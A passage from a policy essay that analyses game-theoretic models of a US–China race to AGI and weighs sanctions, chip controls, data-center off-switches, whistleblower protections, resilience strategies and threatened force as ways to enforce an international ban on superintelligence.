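With a shared cost of 10, speeding up alone raises a country's payoff from 60 to 66. A trade embargo that lowered its payoff by 12 would remove the temptation if inspectors had a 60 percent chance of catching it, because the average penalty would be 7.2, more than the gain of 6. With a shared cost of 25, no penalty is needed. In both cases, fear of a disaster reduces the penalty that must be threatened.

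That fear no longer restrains a country once it believes its rival is racing. In both columns, the country then gains 16 by racing too, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the rival has already exposed everyone to the full danger. A second racer might add to the danger, and they acknowledge that this could change the result. If it doesn't, the country needs evidence that its rival is holding back before it will do the same, so they conclude that cooperation requires verification.

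They also modeled a race over many rounds, with a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive in any given round. Let *C* be what a country earns per round while both are cautious, and *F* what it earns in a round when it speeds up alone. If each country sticks to one choice throughout, caution is stable when

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With a shared cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the payoff from caution has to be only about 0.7 higher per round than the payoff from speeding up, but if the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 6 higher. Restraint is therefore easier to start early, and a working ban would become easier to keep because nobody would expect a rival to succeed soon. A supply of supervised chips that only parties to the ban could buy would raise *C* relative to *F*.

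*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, reached a more pessimistic result. In Root's simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and possible preemptive strikes all made the competition worse. Cooperation became possible when Root added dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

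Root's simplest game supports the forecast behind MAIM that rivals will sabotage each other, but it also shows that the sabotage leaves both worse off. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two countries are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that a state races only because it doubts that the other will stop. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Racing would then risk a great-power war and loss of control, so each state should prefer mutual restraint.

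None of this work shows directly that a ban would hold. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will build AGI, so their cautious option is to develop it more slowly. A government would see nothing to gain from winning the race if it thought any superintelligence would kill everyone. If it dismissed the danger, it would put *c* near zero, and only a penalty or a reward would hold it back.

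### Stopping a project without attacking it

Sanctions can work, but they take time. Years of restrictions on Iran's oil and banks helped produce the 2015 agreement, under which Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. The next year, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. Sanctions, like military threats, therefore need to come with a credible assurance that a country that complies won't be punished anyway.

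Control of the chip supply could provide that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without restraining anyone else, the next country might take a couple of years to reach today's frontier. Refusing to sell it chips would delay it further. But better algorithms would weaken the controls. At the rate of progress they assume, 100 chips five years from now could do the work of about 24,000 today. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

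The parties would have more time to respond to cheating if they dismantled most AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give sanctions a much better chance of working. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI. This makes their agreement more attractive to join but more dependent on a quick response to cheating. Governments that want to avoid threatening force should consider giving up more of the hardware.

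Inspectors could also get help from people inside a secret project. The book's draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. The book estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are essential. If a secret project needed 200 of them and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would. The Soviet biological weapons program kept far more people quiet for well over a decade, which is a reason to doubt such figures. A police state can watch its scientists and threaten their families, so their decisions would not be independent.

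The book's proposed off-switches for American and Chinese data centers look more promising than sanctions against a powerful party, because they act at once and kill nobody. A nuclear-armed state would believe a threat of shutdown much more readily than a threat of missiles. But it would also worry that its rival might use the switch during a war over Taiwan, or that a hacker might trigger it. Chips that need regular license renewals would be less dangerous, since officials could let some licenses expire and restore them after a false alarm.

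Switches in declared buildings would not affect a secret building, while licenses built into every new chip would cover smuggled chips too. Older chips would lack these licenses, and an expert with physical access might be able to remove them from newer chips. Scher and colleagues expect to rely on inspectors at first, while engineers develop chips that are harder to tamper with.

Persuasion could reduce the need for all of these measures. Governments tightened the ozone treaty as the evidence against CFCs grew, while there was still time to repair the damage. Evidence about superintelligence may remain less clear until it is too late. Persuading most governments would still be very useful, because they would share intelligence and refuse to sell chips to the others. But the Soviet example shows that leaders may accept a danger to their own people when they think a rival is taking the same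 risk, so persuasion would work best alongside inspections.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would prefer that states not threaten each other's AI projects at all. Mazarr's proposed mutual promise not to attack is part of a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. Under this strategy, the United States and China could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI everywhere, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and protect itself against attacks and accidents. Protective measures would include dispersing data centers, strengthening cybersecurity, and practicing how to run essential services during a disruption.

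Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for laboratories to test its discoveries and for factories to make its products. No single moment would give one country total dominance, so neither side would have a good reason to start a war. Mazarr also wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate, as in the Cold War, instead of threatening to act first.

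Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy has a similar aim. They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could survive a dangerous transition however it went. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

Both strategies address the danger of war more directly than a ban does, and neither requires Washington to make threats that China would doubt. They also suit governments that will not agree to stop development. But they would allow superintelligence to be built, and dispersed, well-defended data centers would be harder for anyone to shut down if the AI in them got out of control. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger would expect these strategies to keep the peace but not to stop superintelligence from killing everyone.

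The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly AI will improve and whether people could correct its mistakes. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is some evidence against a slow transition, though a doubling is far from a sudden leap. Mazarr admits that leaders who expect a sudden shift might act on that belief even if it is wrong, and that the United States and China trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

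### The remaining case for force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe states would break any moratorium not backed by a threat. The book's treaty was drafted in the hope that most leaders will come to fear superintelligence, but with force available against those who wrongly expect to benefit from it. This is a good argument, because one unpersuaded government could be enough to defeat the ban. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has hoarded unlocked chips, refuses inspections and is a month from finishing a huge training run. Sanctions would take too long and the chips can't be shut down remotely, so its neighbors could only sabotage the project, attack it or let it finish.

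A state gets into that position only after several earlier measures have failed. Tracking chips and dismantling large clusters would make such cases rarer but could not rule them out. If the holdout had nuclear weapons, the ban would have to depend mainly on that state's own fear of superintelligence, its need for foreign chips and its confidence that others had stopped developing superintelligence. Military threats are therefore easiest to use against states that outsiders can most easily stop by other means.

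Military force is always possible, but that is little evidence that a ban needs to threaten it. The United States could bomb a foreign factory that made CFCs, but nobody thinks that is why other countries stopped making them. If a ban left out force, countries could still attack, and the draft's limits on attacks would be lost. But a great power may stay out of a ban because it promises punishment, as Baruch's plan showed.

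The kind of promise not to attack that Mazarr describes could make such a clause easier to accept. The parties could promise never to attack an AI project in a country that admitted inspectors and followed their orders, and reserve force for countries that refused. A government deciding whether to join would then know that cooperating would protect it, which the present draft doesn't make explicit.
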